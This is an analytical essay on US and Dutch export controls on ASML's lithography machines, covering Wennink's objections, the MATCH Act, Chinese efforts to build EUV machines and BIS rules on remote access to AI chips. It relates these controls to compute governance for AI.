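Facts about fairness are mostly irrelevant to a claim about security, because a policy can spread its burdens unfairly and still make a country safer. But inconsistency can show what officials feared. If they had thought that any EUV-made chip in China was dangerous, they would have stopped American companies from selling them there much earlier. More likely, they were worried about China's ability to make such chips itself, which the Bureau said in October 2022 would be contrary to American security interests.

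Wennink's objections bear most directly on the security case's claim that denial will work. In the same interview, he doubted that the EUV ban was achieving its purpose, according to Techzine's *ASML CEO questions export restrictions*. If DUV machines and American etching tools let SMIC make much of the progress the ban was meant to prevent, the ban gave the US less security than its supporters hoped. His successor, Fouquet, had just as much reason to play down the controls' effect, yet he said in September 2024 that they were slowing Chinese chipmaking.

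### Ideology, money or security

Fouquet said this at an investor conference in New York, where he also said that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time. He thought the national security case was getting "harder and harder" to make, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. A month later he asked for "a more rational discussion" of the curbs (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*). That sounds a lot like Wennink's complaint about missing facts, but Wennink blamed ideology rather than economic motives.

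Some evidence supports Fouquet's view. Sullivan said in his 2022 speech that America's technological edge was both a domestic and a national security issue, whereas the officials behind the 2019 file had insisted that EUV machines were not an economic matter. By April 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was describing lithography exports as crucial to winning "the AI and broader technology competition" (*Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026), a much wider aim than keeping better weapons out of Chinese hands.

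But Fouquet did not name a beneficiary in the published remarks, and it is hard to say which American company was supposed to profit. No American firm makes EUV machines, so none could take the orders that ASML lost. The October 2022 rules also hit American toolmakers, which by Wennink's own figures depended on China more than ASML did. It is more plausible that these companies, once restricted themselves, had good reason to want foreign suppliers under the same rules.

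The Dutch government cites national security as its reason. In 2026 a member of parliament asked how it would keep legitimate security concerns about China from doing disproportionate economic harm to European companies. Sjoerdsma (2026) answered on 15 June that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns, that its approach was still "surgical", and that national security was decisive. He did not explain how the government would recognise disproportionate harm.

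In the same answers he opposed the MATCH Act, under which allies would normally refuse export licences for China. The Dutch government and the bill's American supporters therefore largely agree about the danger, but disagree about how much to give up to reduce it and who should decide.

The best evidence for Wennink's charge is that the Trump administration began its campaign against the EUV sale in 2018, but officials did not seriously investigate the matter until early 2021, under Biden, according to the programme notes of Betrouwbare Bronnen. The US also changed its rules to get the result it wanted. It could claim authority over a foreign product if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and one of Reuters' sources said that an official audit had found ASML's EUV machine below that threshold. In 2023, according to Van der Lugt, the US lowered the threshold to zero for ASML's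 equipment.

The government seems to have already made up its mind, but the audit was about legal authority and does not show that the security argument was wrong. The 2019 file also suggests that officials had at least some analysis to support their position when they pressed Rutte, though outsiders can't check its quality.

Wennink had unproven convictions of his own. In Hannover he said open borders could help bring Western values to China, because Chinese employees of Western companies pick up an open culture. That may be true, but Computable reports no evidence for it, and ASML should have some after decades in China.

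Wennink also had an obvious commercial interest. According to the notes of Betrouwbare Bronnen, he concentrated on protecting ASML's monopoly and earning enough to pay for the next generation of machines. That interest is a good reason to check his figures, but it doesn't make them false. Van der Lugt, who is sympathetic to ASML but works elsewhere, independently makes the same point about American etching tools. Wennink's interest shows more in the comparisons he chose. The contrast between 15% and 25% made ASML look like the company that had given up the most. By early 2024 China's share of ASML's machine sales was far higher, and he does not repeat the comparison in the published accounts of the BNR interview that summer.

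## What do his remarks imply for controlling AI computing power?

Wennink's reported remarks are about chip machines and trade, and he doesn't discuss AI safety in either account of the BNR interview. Any lesson for controlling AI is therefore an inference from his argument. But his objections also matter for compute governance, the attempt to steer or limit AI development by controlling the chips and data centres it needs, because it depends on the same machines and the same company.

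### From the machine to the data centre

Developers need computing power to train an AI model and to run it each time someone uses it. This power comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them, using ASML's EUV lithography machines to print the finest layers. The factories that make the memory chips that feed data to these processors also need lithography machines. A shortage of these machines therefore leads to a shortage of chips, and later of data-centre capacity.

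Regulators have far less to track at the start of the AI chip supply chain than at the end. ASML had produced 340 EUV machines by July 2026, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* Those machines print millions of AI chips, which data centres in many countries rent out to many more customers. Because only ASML makes EUV machines, a buyer who can't get a Dutch licence can't buy one from another company.

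Controlling the first link also has drawbacks. It works slowly, since a factory can go on printing chips with the machines it already has, and it restricts more than AI chips, because a DUV machine that prints those can print chips for cars too.

Governments currently use this link against China and a few other countries, while the companies with the strongest models are American. So the controls affect who has computing power, but not how safely anyone uses it. Someone who worries about advanced AI in general would want limits that bind American companies as well. Restricting lithography machines could in principle do this, because TSMC also needs ASML's machines to expand leading-edge production. But the Dutch would give up much more than their Chinese sales, and would need very convincing reasons.

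### Will China build its own machines?

In 2023 Wennink warned that pressure would make China redouble its efforts to develop its own machines. ASML still argues this. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the company has called the MATCH Act a terrible idea that would speed up Chinese equipment-making. The warning is an argument against the controls only if it means that China will succeed sooner than it would have without them. China could try harder, or even succeed, without the controls having sped it up.

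China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but The Economist found that most industry experts considered this unrealistic and thought a fully functional machine could take a decade, though they conceded that China was moving faster than they had expected.

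It is much less clear that the controls caused this, because China would very likely have wanted its own machines anyway. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, well before the US began to press the Dutch. Gore-Langton also mentions a 2018 American court ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets.

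The controls plausibly increased demand for Chinese chipmaking machines. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to struggle with an inferior Chinese machine, and a toolmaker without customers can't find out what is wrong with its product. The US and the Netherlands gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked by blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China.

Something similar has already happened with AI chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to establish (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relays the claim from The Register). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of the market. Beijing's own push for self-reliance is a reason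 for this alongside the American controls, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

Market share is a poor measure of computing power, because Huawei can lead a market that is still short of chips, as seems to be the case now. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives estimates that the Ascend 910C achieves 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, when running a trained language model. These estimates are rough, but they fit what one would expect from a factory that has to use multipatterning. Some American experts think this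 method could still give China millions of advanced chips, which is compatible with today's shortage if production keeps growing.

The best Chinese AI models trail the leading American ones by months rather than years, a smaller gap than the one in chips. The model gap is weak evidence about the effect of the lithography controls, because Chinese developers haven't had to rely on Chinese chips. They have bought Nvidia's legally and rented them in foreign data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the US Senate in December 2026 that smugglers bring some in as well. The model gap therefore reflects the weaknesses in all the controls together.

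If the Dutch had let ASML deliver under the 2018 licence, China would probably have had EUV machines for several years by now, and therefore more and better AI chips. It would still have wanted to build its own machines, but less urgently. So the controls have most likely set China's AI computing power back some years, but also brought forward the day when it no longer needs ASML.

Whether that was a good exchange depends mostly on timing. Wennink's warning is serious if the rivalry lasts for decades, as he expects. It matters much less if the most dangerous developments in AI come within a few years, because a lead that lasts into the 2030s would cover that period. The warning also applies to anyone who wants to limit AI worldwide, because once China makes EUV machines, no group of countries could restrict the supply without China.

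### The machine that may have gone missing

In June 2026, American suspicion that an EUV machine was operating in China tested how well such machines can be tracked. ASML told US officials that it knew the exact location of all 340, including 26 that customers had taken out of service, and that none was in China. The Economist reports that only ASML can transport the machines, that it monitors them online, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories. According to Gore-Langton, the company also argues that the machines need constant servicing, so one could hardly run without its knowledge.

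The US has not published any evidence. Anonymous officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and cited exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML also denies. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". In early July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said the government was not investigating the allegation.

Many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine reached China, and ASML's account makes that view convincing. Some think it more plausible that components did, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The decommissioned machines would be a sensible place to start checking, since removing a part from one wouldn't interrupt chip production.

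This is fairly encouraging for compute governance, because few other technologies of comparable importance exist in such small numbers. But the records belong to ASML, and the American officials evidently did not trust them. An independent inspector could visit every EUV machine in the world in a reasonable time and settle that part of the argument. Knowledge would be much harder for inspectors to track. The Shenzhen team did not need a stolen machine to build its prototype, because its members had worked at ASML.

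### Forcing the allies to agree

The supply chain for AI computing power starts with chip-making machines from a Dutch company, so the US needs the Dutch government's help to keep them from China. The MATCH Act is an attempt to compel that help. In June Sjoerdsma described the draft as requiring country-wide controls with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse by default, whatever the buyer intended to do. The controls would apply to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would cover servicing as well as sales. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that the US could apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology, and companies that disobeyed would face heavy fines.

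*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that Republican senator Pete Ricketts, a leading backer of the MATCH Act, argues that keeping chipmaking equipment out of China is necessary to hold back the country's chip industry. Gregory Allen, who used to direct strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Centre, does not believe voluntary requests to companies will work. He told The Economist, "I support making it illegal to do this."

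Their case is strongest on servicing, because a ban on new sales comes rather late. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, though, Chinese factories' yields (the share of chips that work) would fall within 12 to 18 months. IO+ cites no source for either figure, but such a fall is consistent with Van der Putten's point that the machines depend on ASML's maintenance, which gives outsiders leverage even over machines China already has.

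The 150 days partly defeat this purpose. Chinese chipmakers used the months before the 2024 restrictions to buy machines, and they would presumably use another five months to buy spare parts. Each threat to withdraw servicing also gives them a reason to train their own technicians, so the US loses some leverage even if it never withdraws servicing.

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country making the decision. Sjoerdsma told parliament that every country is responsible for its own laws, and that under EU rules officials judge each application on its merits. An export control, in his words, is not an export ban. Judging case by case allows harmless trade, such as a machine for a factory that makes car chips. But it depends on knowing what the customer will do, and ASML's deliveries to a Chinese military institute show how hard that can be. It also suits AI badly, because a country's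 computing power depends on its total chip production. Officials who look at one application at a time could approve many machines that each seem harmless but together add up to a large supply.

Dutch ministers also see a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which manufacturers can only make with some of the latest EUV machines, while Congress wants to stop ASML from maintaining older DUV machines there. This is a new version of Wennink's 2022 complaint about fairness. It is a good complaint, because if Chinese AI is dangerous enough to justify coercing an ally, it is hard to see why the US would itself sell China the better product.

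Supporters of the bill would reply that they oppose those sales too. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. One of the AI chip bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports all three bills.

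The package had not become law by 5 December. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. But the draft that Sjoerdsma described in June already provided for servicing licences, which officials would normally refuse. Unless the final text drops the presumption of refusal, the change may make little difference.

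European governments have become more outspoken as the vote approaches. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state owns that outlet and has an interest in publicising disagreements among allies, but Jetten's position is not in doubt. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he planned to raise the bill with the US president at the G20 summit in Miami. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle export controls by consultation. According to 葉, who draws on foreign press reports, a senior European official said that the White House had answered EU questions only by saying that Congress was acting on its own initiative.

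Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but also that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He has not said what the cabinet would do if the bill passes. In June he said that European law offers ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using them. His position offers much less protection than Wennink wanted from Europe.

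China could also punish ASML for complying with American rules. A Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign companies that help to carry out another country's extraterritorial rules, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. When the Dutch government recently took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers.

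Wennink's charge of ideology matters most in practice for Dutch cooperation. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," Sjoerdsma said in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right. The US has enough leverage to get the Dutch to sign on to controls, but it also needs Dutch officials to look for leaks and question suspicious customers. They will do that more willingly if they have seen good evidence of the danger.

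### What ASML stands to lose

China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. IO+ reports a warning by the company's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. It does not give the base year, which makes a large difference:

- Measured against 2025, the loss would be €4.6 to €4.9 billion, a little under half of what ASML earned in China.
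- Measured against 2026, when ASML expects only about 20% of its sales to come from China, the ban would wipe out 70–75% of its Chinese revenue.

The second result looks too high for maintenance alone. Either Dassen had a year like 2025 in mind, or he included the machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if nobody could maintain them. Using different assumptions, JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion in sales at risk, which would be most of ASML's sales in China.

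ASML could survive any of these losses. According to Quell, demand from AI gave ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its quarterly profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion. Based on 2025 figures, a servicing ban would cost ASML less in a year than half of that quarter's sales. The economic objection to the controls is therefore weaker than it was in early 2024, when China bought almost half of ASML's machines. The objection Wennink stressed, about obligations to customers, has not weakened.

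### Controls on chips and on remote access

The US can also act further down the supply chain, where it depends less on the Netherlands. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in third countries.

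Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold, a small fraction of the number of chips in the largest training clusters. The rule counts data centres that operate as a linked whole together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across them. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

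This kind of control works much faster than one on machines, since an operator can cut off a customer at once. It is also more precise, because it applies to large amounts of AI computing without affecting car chips. But it is harder to enforce, because officials have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and the chips are small enough to smuggle. The Bureau cited the risk of diversion when it added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. One of the bills attached to the defence package would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. ASML says it already does this for every EUV machine.

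These rules do little about chips that China designs and makes itself. Only controls on machines and other equipment in Chinese factories can limit that supply. So as Chinese companies switch from Nvidia to Huawei, US chip rules will achieve less, and the US will probably ask more of the Netherlands.
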